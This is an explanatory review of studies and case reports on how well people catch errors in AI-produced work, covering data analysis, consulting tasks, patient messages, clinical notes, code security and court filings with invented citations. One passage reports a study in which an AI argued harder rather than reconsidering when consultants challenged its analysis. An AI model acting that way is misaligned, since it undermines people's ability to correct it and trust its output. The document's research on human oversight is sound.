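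### What experts and novices produced

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks had the flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model | 6 | 9 |
| Had the circular flaw | 4 | 7 |
| Ran the full analysis and showed all the required outputs | 2 | 6 |
| Average score for sound methods | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |

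The averages for methods and understanding leave out a few participants who had produced too little to score.

Expertise made no clear difference to how often the models contained the flaw. Four of the six experts produced a flawed model, and at the novices' rate between four and five would have. Only two participants, both of them data scientists, showed that they recognised the problem. Two novices produced models without the flaw, but no novice recognised it, so those two couldn't have known that their models were sound in this respect.

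The groups differed more in how well they understood their own notebooks. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which model they had used, how they had defined a departure, what information it used, what was missing from the data, and whether the model was circular. Three of the eight experts scored zero, and the other five must have averaged about 82 percent. No novice scored above 60 percent.

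The experts seem to have scored low because they paid too little attention to the work. One data scientist with more than ten years' experience handed the work to three agents, looked at none of the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the result. The participant said they don't verify thousands of lines of code and usually work this way.

Several novices seem to have had a competence gap, because they paid attention and it didn't help. One designer read most of the agent's output aloud and submitted a complete notebook, then scored zero on understanding. Another designer said they "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. This designer was the least comfortable of all 20 participants with delegating to AI, but delegated anyway because they didn't know how to do the work.

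### Involvement and finished work

Two researchers rated on a five-point scale how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more tended to understand their notebooks better (a correlation of 0.73) but finish less of the assignment (−0.59). The seven people with the highest understanding scores completed 30 percent of their notebooks on average, compared with 76 percent for the other 11 who were scored.

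The short time limit probably explains part of this trade-off, since someone with a whole day could both finish the notebook and study it. But many people do peripheral tasks in a hurry, so the limit was not entirely artificial. Expertise may also have contributed by making people more involved and better able to understand the result.

Participants' descriptions of how they work with AI often did not match what they did. Before the task, they chose one of five descriptions of the role AI agents can play in their job, ranging from an agent that works alone to one that needs continuous human involvement. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than their answer suggested, and none were more involved, with an average gap of about one point on the five-point scale. Among the experts, three were less involved and five were more involved, and the average gap was close to zero.

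Ma and colleagues say that the novices overclaimed, but the novices were asked about their usual work. A designer may supervise AI closely when designing and much less closely when building a statistical model. If so, the gap supports the hypothesis about peripheral work, although nobody observed the designers doing design work. The measurement was also rough. The two researchers initially gave the same rating in only half of the sessions, though they never differed by more than one point.

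Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were also more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better.

These results come from 20 people at one company who rated their own expertise and did one task with one agent. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The experiment had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the novices would have made the same mistake alone or produced nothing.

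### Asking the agent to check itself

Some novices tried to make up for what they didn't know by asking the agent to review its own work. One had several agents criticise one another. Another wrote only two prompts all session, first to give the instructions and then to ask whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both participants submitted complete notebooks, and neither discovered the flaw.

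The AI could easily answer yes to the second prompt truthfully, because a circular model still has code, predictions and an accuracy score. The participant needed to ask whether that score meant anything, but thinking to ask this requires some of the expertise they lacked. Even a precise question may not be enough. The researchers used another AI model to help grade the notebooks, and it sometimes missed the circular flaw even though its marking guide described it.

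Objecting to the AI's answer can also backfire. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). When they challenged an AI's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that this compromises the entire approach of keeping a human in the loop. That conclusion is too strong for tasks where the person can check the answer independently, but a biologist who can only argue with the AI about statistics will probably lose the argument.

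### When people know they should look for errors

An overseer may miss an error simply because they don't expect one. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues asked participants, after the main task, to improve a plan and criticise a notebook for a different analysis without using AI. The notebook contained eight planted defects. Nine of the 20 participants noticed that it compared only departments and ignored seniority, and five noticed that it had dropped everyone who never used the product under study.

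Nobody, including the experts, reported that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or that the write-up never mentioned the main result, a correlation of almost zero. To find these defects, participants had to compare the text with the code or the numbers. Some may have seen a defect without writing it down, since they had only 30 minutes for both exercises.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, did more to encourage careful checking. They recruited 10 marketing, sales and business-development professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science, and showed them eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. Participants saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis but not the code. The researchers warned them in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, asked them to restate its method in their own words,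 and offered a bonus to the three best performers.

Participants still missed many serious flaws and caught none consistently. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the 10 participants noticed. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.

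A competence gap can therefore involve more than missing technical knowledge. These people knew about holidays but didn't apply that knowledge to a technical explanation. They spotted mistakes in the AI's output more easily than omissions. The accountant in Anthropic's example, who has never used Python but notices when a script breaks an accounting rule, may be unusually good at connecting the two fields.

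In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of nine participants noticed that only one price had been tested. When the researchers also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But in four of the other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw alternatives. The groups were small and some of the flaws were debatable omissions, so the results are better evidence that people miss errors than of how many they miss.

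### Consultants doing data science

Larger experiments show that AI can greatly improve people's work outside their field, even if they remain poor at checking it. In early 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared BCG consultants who used ChatGPT with others who used only conventional online resources (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). The 487 participants each attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes per task. The researchers scored their work against that of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

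Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 18 points higher in prediction. In coding, they came within 14 points of the data scientists. According to BCG, even those who had never written code reached 84 percent of the data scientists' score, compared with 29 percent for similar consultants without ChatGPT.

But the coding score gives credit for each correct step. The task was to clean and combine two datasets and find the five customers with the highest average spending, and a single wrong step could change the list. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the task after using ChatGPT got everything right, and none of those without it did. A manager would usually have received a wrong list from either group.

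BCG thinks the consultants did well in coding partly because they often clean data with other software and knew what a correct result should look like. They could judge the output without being able to read the code. In the prediction task, the consultants had to build a model from football results and assess how reliable it was. Those who pasted the whole task into ChatGPT risked getting an answer to the wrong question, and BCG reports that consultants with AI were more likely to be misled than those without it. The group with AI still had the higher average score.

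The statistics task included some checking, because participants had to correct a faulty analysis plan presented as AI output. The higher scores suggest that ChatGPT can help a non-specialist evaluate AI work, but the scores also cover other skills, such as interpreting graphs and calculating probabilities.

Using ChatGPT did not improve people's judgment of what it could do. When the researchers afterwards described problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve and asked how likely it was to answer them correctly, consultants who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not. This overconfidence could lead them to check its work too little.

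AI can mislead people in their core work too. In an earlier experiment, BCG gave consultants tasks that they could do on their own. When the AI was not good enough at a task, consultants who used it did worse than those who did not.

These experiments used an early version of GPT-4, so newer models would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a more recent field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, provides evidence of broad benefits. Individuals working with AI on new product ideas matched the performance of teams without AI. The experiment measured the quality of the work but not whether people could find errors in it.

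### Corrections that make the work worse

A person who lacks expertise may also damage good output while trying to improve it. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at a large British firm. The specialists were web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's site. Marketing and technology staff tried the same work, some of them with the company's AI tools.

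According to Candelon and Bojinov's account in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (2026), both groups of outsiders planned an article with AI about as well as the specialists. The marketing staff also matched the specialists in writing it, but the technology staff did not. In interviews, technology staff described cutting text that seemed too promotional. Some made articles too short for search engines or removed lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

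The simple model of supervision in the theory section leaves out this kind of harm, because in that model a check can only remove errors. In the radiology experiment, physicians from other specialties similarly rejected more of the correct diagnoses than radiologists did. A manager who responds to weak supervision by telling people to edit AI drafts more thoroughly may get worse drafts if the editors don't know what a good one looks like.

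### Code that works but is not secure

For many programmers, security is peripheral to making a program work. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment had 47 participants, and the assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model that predates the agent of the same name.

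Other experiments had more mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one with 58 students, in which AI increased critical security bugs by at most 10 percent, and another in which AI improved security only on complex tasks.

In one experiment, 44 professional developers each attempted one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. The easier program had to make an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one had to read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Copilot raised the share of developers who got the harder program working from 45 to 91 percent and cut the average time from 62 to 23 minutes.

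No solution was fully secure in either task, with or without Copilot. For instance, none of the connection programs checked that the server's name matched its security certificate, so an attacker could impersonate the server. Full security is a strict standard, but the developers knew the researchers would evaluate security.

Few of them realised that their programs were insecure. Three of the 44 said so after the task with Copilot, compared with eight after the task without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So Mousavi and colleagues, unlike Perry and colleagues, did not establish that AI made people more overconfident. But Copilot doubled the number of people who got the harder program working, and a working program is much more likely to go into use. AI can therefore increase the number of escaped errors even if it makes each program no less secure.

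Only two developers raised security with Copilot in their own words. After the sessions, the researchers used the saved chats to ask Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42 percent of the missing server-name checks, but it neither fixed nor mentioned several problems in the Gmail programs. Asking about the right concern can help, but the developer has to think of it, and some errors may remain.

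### Whether people learn to check the work

A competence gap might close over time if people learned from the AI while using it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

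The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The point difference in the paper implies a slightly smaller gap, about 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

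How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the most curious or capable may have been the ones who asked more questions.

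The programmers were working in their own profession, which probably made the explanations easier to follow. A biologist who asks why a script includes a correction may need to learn several other ideas to understand the answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, one designer spent the session asking sensible questions about the data, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

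Results from other trials conflict on the overall effect on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI reduced later performance without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

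AI help doesn't necessarily make code easier to understand in the moment. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants with and without AI scored 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4 on questions about code they had just studied. In a test of mental workload, those with AI reacted about 11 percent more slowly to a signal, which suggests they were working harder. An overseer who asks AI to explain code may therefore have to understand both the code and the explanation.

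## Physicians checking AI-drafted messages and notes

Many participants in the whole-task experiments lacked some of the knowledge they needed to judge the AI's work, so it is hard to tell how often they didn't look closely. Physicians who check AI-drafted messages and visit notes usually have the medical knowledge, but they do much of this writing between appointments or after hours. If they miss medical errors, it is more likely because they didn't read closely than because they didn't know enough to notice.

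The pressure comes partly from patient portals, the websites and apps patients use to write to their clinics. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that message volume rose to 157 percent above its pre-pandemic level and that heavy use has continued. Many American hospitals now have software that drafts a reply to each message. The physician can send the draft, edit it, or write a new reply.

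### Four planted errors

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch mistakes in such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

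- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that gave generic advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that can also cause vomiting

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, they caught about a third of the errors, which is an estimate of *vd* in the earlier model.

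Between seven and nine physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

Nineteen of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, and 18 trusted them. Fifteen considered them safe to use, including at least 14 who had just sent a reply containing an error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became complacent because most of the drafts were sound. If so, the problem could be worse in a clinic where errors are rarer than four in 18. They also suggest that a plausible draft can stop a physician from considering other diagnoses. A physician might find nothing false in a draft about stomach viruses, because only the parent's description of the child reveals the problem.

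The results are consistent with an attention gap but don't prove that it caused every miss. Ordinary medical training is enough to recognise a possible blood clot, but vaccination guidance changes often, and some physicians may not have known that the advice was out of date. A follow-up study could separate the two explanations by telling physicians that the draft contained an error.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual.

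### How clinicians use drafts in practice

Hospital records show that clinicians accept far less of what the AI writes. Most of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed were simulations, but several followed clinicians using drafts for real messages. In one, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that 162 clinicians used an average of 20 percent of the drafts. They spent as much time as before reading messages and writing replies, but reported less workload and exhaustion. English and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used only 12 percent of more than 21,000 drafts.

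Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. In the published examples, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. The longer reading time suggests that they looked at the drafts, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked them against the patient's record.

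In another hospital study (Afshar et al., 2024), clinicians sent 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. They used 17.5 percent of the drafts at first and 35.8 percent after nurses joined, so the share of used drafts that they barely edited would be between 7 and 15 percent.

Results from a large New York health system are similar. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent after the hospital refined the AI's instructions. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response, so staff had more text to deal with. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that replying with a draft was about 20 seconds (7 percent) faster.

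Low uptake protects patients, because an unused draft can't mislead anyone. In a study of hypothetical messages from cancer patients, also in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7 percent of AI drafts, or 70 of every 1,000, posed a risk of severe harm or death. If clinicians used every draft and missed two thirds of the errors, roughly 47 dangerous replies per 1,000 drafts would reach patients. If they missed the same share but used only a fifth of the drafts, chosen without regard to whether they were sound, the number would fall to roughly 9.

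In both cases, nearly 5 percent of the replies based on a draft would be dangerous. Low uptake reduces the number of errors that get past review but does not by itself improve the checking. The true rate is probably lower, because clinicians reject some drafts for being wrong and newer models may make fewer dangerous errors.

### Editing a draft and catching its errors

Clinicians can edit nearly every draft they use and still miss most clinical errors, because they often edit for other reasons. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues estimated how much editing AI drafts would need at Dartmouth Health, a largely rural health system, in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). They collected 146,000 patient-clinician exchanges, trained models on most of them, and tested the models on 700 messages in three sets. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what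 the clinician would have to add or delete.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the portal as already using AI drafts. But according to the paper, the hospital did not let the researchers' models answer live messages, so its results are estimates rather than records of actual editing.

The best models would have reduced editing by 25 to 26 percent. But when Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24 percent. Clinicians evidently disagree a great deal about what to write, even when none of them has made a mistake. For example, some like to tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse, while others consider such instructions a burden. A heavily edited draft may therefore have contained no errors.

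The study also shows what the drafts tended to leave out. This table compares clinicians' replies with those of three small AI models given no special training or guidance for the task.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models usually offered an assessment where a clinician would often have asked a question. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy physician could shorten the AI's reply and make it warmer without noticing that this question was missing.

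Similarly, drafts that clinicians expect to edit less may not be much more correct. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. They thought drafts from two hospital-managed AI systems would need less editing than drafts from Epic, a major supplier of medical records software. The hospital's drafts were better mainly in completeness and empathy, and the differences in correctness were smaller.

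Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) made few changes to AI-written answers to patients' questions, and most of those changes shortened the text. The average answer shrank by about a quarter. One doctor deleted a sentence warning that medications used during surgery might cause drowsiness. The cut may have been sensible, but it shows that editing for length can also remove medical information.

Edits to AI drafts don't necessarily improve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system interviewed patients and wrote notes for a supervising physician. The physicians often edited the notes, mostly to make them more concise. An independent panel found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. The notes may have needed little correction, but a hospital that used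 the number of edits to measure supervision would have recorded a high level of it.

### Errors in AI-written visit notes

Physicians also use AI to write notes about their appointments. An ambient scribe records the conversation, transcribes it, and drafts a note for the physician to review and sign. Physicians were present at the visit, so they should be well placed to spot mistakes if they still remember what was said.

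*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians who tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of its draft notes with a short questionnaire. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented information in 11.5 percent, and material from the conversation that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 percent. In 5.3 percent of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the physician's plan.

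These figures leave out any errors the physicians overlooked, since nobody compared the notes with recordings. The physicians also answered questions about each type of error, which may have made them more careful than they would be with an ordinary note.

Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes. In the 960 notes with editing records, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 15 percent of the notes untouched. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 2 to 69 percent. Some untouched notes may have been checked and needed no changes, since about two thirds of the assessed drafts had no errors that the physicians considered a concern.

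Some evidence suggests that review removes many errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in notes made with speech recognition. But transcribing speech is simpler than deciding what belongs in a note, and the reviewer of a transcript may be a professional transcriptionist, as in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a physician working alone would catch an ambient scribe's errors.

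Physicians correct many medical details in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes from 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40 percent involved tests or procedures, 30 percent symptoms and 27 percent medications. Only 7 percent involved language style.

The contrast with the shortened replies in the messaging studies may reflect the different purposes of notes and messages. A note is a legal and billing record that other clinicians rely on, so physicians have more reason to get its details right. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers did not check whether the final versions were correct. They also had no recordings, so they could not tell which edits corrected an error and which added something the physician had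 not said aloud.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

O'Kane and colleagues write that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the physician has to remember the appointment, work out what the note should contain, and then notice that something is missing. If a draft wrongly states that a patient has diabetes, the physician can compare that statement with what they know.

Suppose a patient mentions weight loss and fatigue during a visit about knee pain, and the draft describes only the knee. Every sentence is accurate, so a physician who carefully checks each one will approve the note. A colleague who reads it months later won't know the patient had symptoms that might need further tests.

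Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) said that AI scribes often left out negative answers, such as a patient's statement that they had no history of cancer. These answers matter because they show which diagnoses the physician considered and why some seemed unlikely. The 30 clinicians also described false statements that were easier to recognise than these omissions, including a note that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history.

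Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47 percent of note sentences contained invented information and that the notes omitted 3.45 percent of transcript sentences. Of the invented sentences, 44 percent could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. But a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, so harmful omissions may still outnumber harmful inventions.

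Physicians fill some of the gaps in AI-drafted notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. Some of these words may have described examination findings that nobody had spoken aloud, which the scribe could not have captured. The additions don't show how many gaps the physicians missed.

A list of what each kind of note must contain could make some omissions show up as blanks. It would work for predictable items such as allergies or medication doses, but not for an unexpected remark about weight loss.

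### Whether physicians edit less over time

Evidence on whether physicians become more complacent as they get used to AI drafts is limited and hard to interpret. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians gained access to AI, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in a comparison group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The study also compared periods before and after AI became available, rather than tracking how editing changed as physicians gained experience with it.

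Clinicians also differ widely in how much they edit AI drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies a small group who barely edit their AI notes and another who edit heavily. A hospital's average amount of editing could stay the same even if some of its physicians stopped reading their drafts.

Time records give little sign that physicians rush through AI notes. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians wrote some notes with an AI scribe and some without. The clinicians spent about as long editing notes written with the scribe (median 19.2 minutes) as notes written without it (median 18.4 minutes). But the measure stopped counting after a minute without keyboard or mouse activity,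 so it could miss careful reading, and the researchers did not check the notes for errors.

Clinicians in these departments came to rely on the scribe more. During the main study, the typical user used it for 16 percent of their notes. By early 2026, 77 percent of active users used it for more than 40 percent. Even if they review each note as carefully as before, more errors could go unnoticed as AI drafts more notes.

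Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how many notes physicians leave unedited, as an early sign of declining vigilance. This number is easy to measure, but it would also rise if the AI improved. The study of software reviewers who approved more AI-written changes over time had the same ambiguity. A hospital could distinguish the two causes by regularly checking a sample of signed notes against recordings, where patients have agreed to this. If unedited notes became more common but errors in the signed versions did not, physicians would probably be editing less because the drafts had improved.

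### Is this writing peripheral?

A reply about ketoacidosis could decide whether a child gets to hospital in time, so calling it peripheral may seem odd. American billing rules treat some messages as medical work. Clinicians can bill for messages that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes over seven days, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

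Much of the inbox is routine. In the Dartmouth data, 56 percent of clinicians' replies dealt with logistics, such as clinic policies, and 34 percent contained a medical assessment. Notes are similarly mixed, since they record medical reasoning but also have to satisfy insurers and lawyers.

Messages and notes are peripheral in that physicians put appointments first. This is risky when what looks like clerical work requires a medical decision. A physician who would immediately suspect ketoacidosis during an appointment may treat a message describing the same symptoms as just another one to clear.

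But the experiment by Biro and colleagues doesn't show that the inbox caused the misses. Physicians also followed wrong AI suggestions in the diagnostic experiments, where diagnosis was their only task. Researchers could test whether the setting matters by giving physicians the same case with the same faulty AI advice, to some as a draft reply in a full inbox and to others as a consultation. If both groups missed the error equally often, the main problem would be how physicians respond to AI advice, whether or not the task is peripheral.

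## Case reports: errors that got past professionals

The physicians in the messaging experiment replied to fictitious patients. Court papers and first-hand accounts describe mistakes in real work, and often include what the person delegated and who noticed the mistake.

### A citation that changed during formatting

The clearest failure on a peripheral task comes from *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing the maker of Claude. The two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's prompts and answers Anthropic had to hand over. In a written statement, an expert witness for Anthropic defended a sample of one million, and one of her footnotes cited a statistics article about margins of error.

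Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained under penalty of perjury how the error got into that footnote in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

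The legal team then checked the citation by hand. They opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported the expert's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They missed the wrong title and authors, along with two smaller wording errors from the same formatting process. The publishers' lawyers found the false citation on the day of a hearing or the day before, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration* reports that the judge later struck part of the expert's statement.

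This was an attention gap, since anyone can compare a title in a footnote with the article's title. The lawyers did the check, but they concentrated on whether the source supported the claim, which takes judgment, and overlooked details that they may not have expected formatting to change.

The side that made the mistake gave this account. Concord Music (2025) objected that the account left unclear how the expert had prepared her statement and how much she had used Claude herself.

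NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes a Washington State case in which responsibility was also unclear. A lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that false citations in them came from two AI tools she said she did not understand how to use. The experts apparently did not check the citations either. When two people work on the same document, each may assume the other has checked the references.

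### An astrophysicist's code and a consultancy's references

In February 2026, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter showed collaborators a new version of his algorithm for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. The update, which he had written with extensive help from an AI, was ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, retells what happened next from an article Sutter published that August. Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The algorithm was handling the edges of the surveys wrongly, so everything that depended on that step was wrong too.

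The code was peripheral in that it served Sutter's research on voids, but the algorithm was his own, so he was much better placed to judge it than the biologist was to judge her script. He understood the problem once someone raised it, which is consistent with an attention gap. However, he called the error subtle, and he might not have found it in the code even if he had looked. The collaborator seems to have noticed it from the talk, without studying the code.

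*How Much Could Replacing Human Expertise With AI Cost You?* (Rastogi, 2025) describes a report on welfare programs that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A welfare researcher noticed the errors almost immediately. Deloitte responded that they did not change its final recommendations.

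Rastogi concludes that either nobody read the report before the firm delivered it, or the people who did lacked the expertise to recognise the false references. Alternatively, competent people may have read the argument but never looked up the sources. The references were peripheral to the consultants' analysis, and searching for the titles would have exposed the invented papers even to someone who knew nothing about welfare policy. The outside researcher may have known the literature too well to need a search. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes invented material in another large consultancy's report, which was about AI.

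### Failures on core work

Several of the best-known failures happened in professionals' own fields. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research, a core part of their job. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

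This seems to be more than an attention gap, even though any lawyer can find out whether a case exists. The lawyers said that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which made checking harder. The judge also found that they consciously avoided the truth after others raised doubts, so telling an overseer about a possible error helps only if the overseer is willing to find it.

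The judge attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example. It then got past two more sets of specialists, at Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both at first added the decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days.

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, also used AI for core work when he wrote an expert statement supporting a Minnesota law on deepfakes. According to AlterNet's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI*, he used OpenAI's GPT-4o to survey the research and draft much of the substance. eDiscovery Today's *Expert on AI Submits Court Declaration with Fake AI Citations* (2025) reports that the statement contained two invented references and an error in the author list of a real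 study.

An opposing lawyer pointed out the problem in November 2024, according to *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024), a page from HLLI, the legal organisation that brought the challenge. GovTech reports that the judge did not dispute that Hancock was qualified, but she threw out his statement and refused to rely on a corrected version.

Compiling references may be peripheral, but Hancock had also delegated the literature survey, which few people were better able to judge. He evidently did not look up every source, possibly because the invented papers supported claims he already believed. That would fit the earlier suggestion that experts may check a plausible draft less carefully.

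Prestige and resources do not reliably prevent these errors. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts that the elite law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report, published that November, that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search.

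Closer checking would not have solved every problem. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who uploaded interview transcripts to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. Writing the statement was probably peripheral to the officer's investigation. The AI appears to have done what the officer asked, so the fault was in the request.

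### Counts of court decisions

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involved people representing themselves rather than professionals. In October, Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a smaller British collection by a barrister, classes 64 percent of its 100 entries as self-represented and 18 percent as involving lawyers. It includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it does not establish how often each group makes errors.

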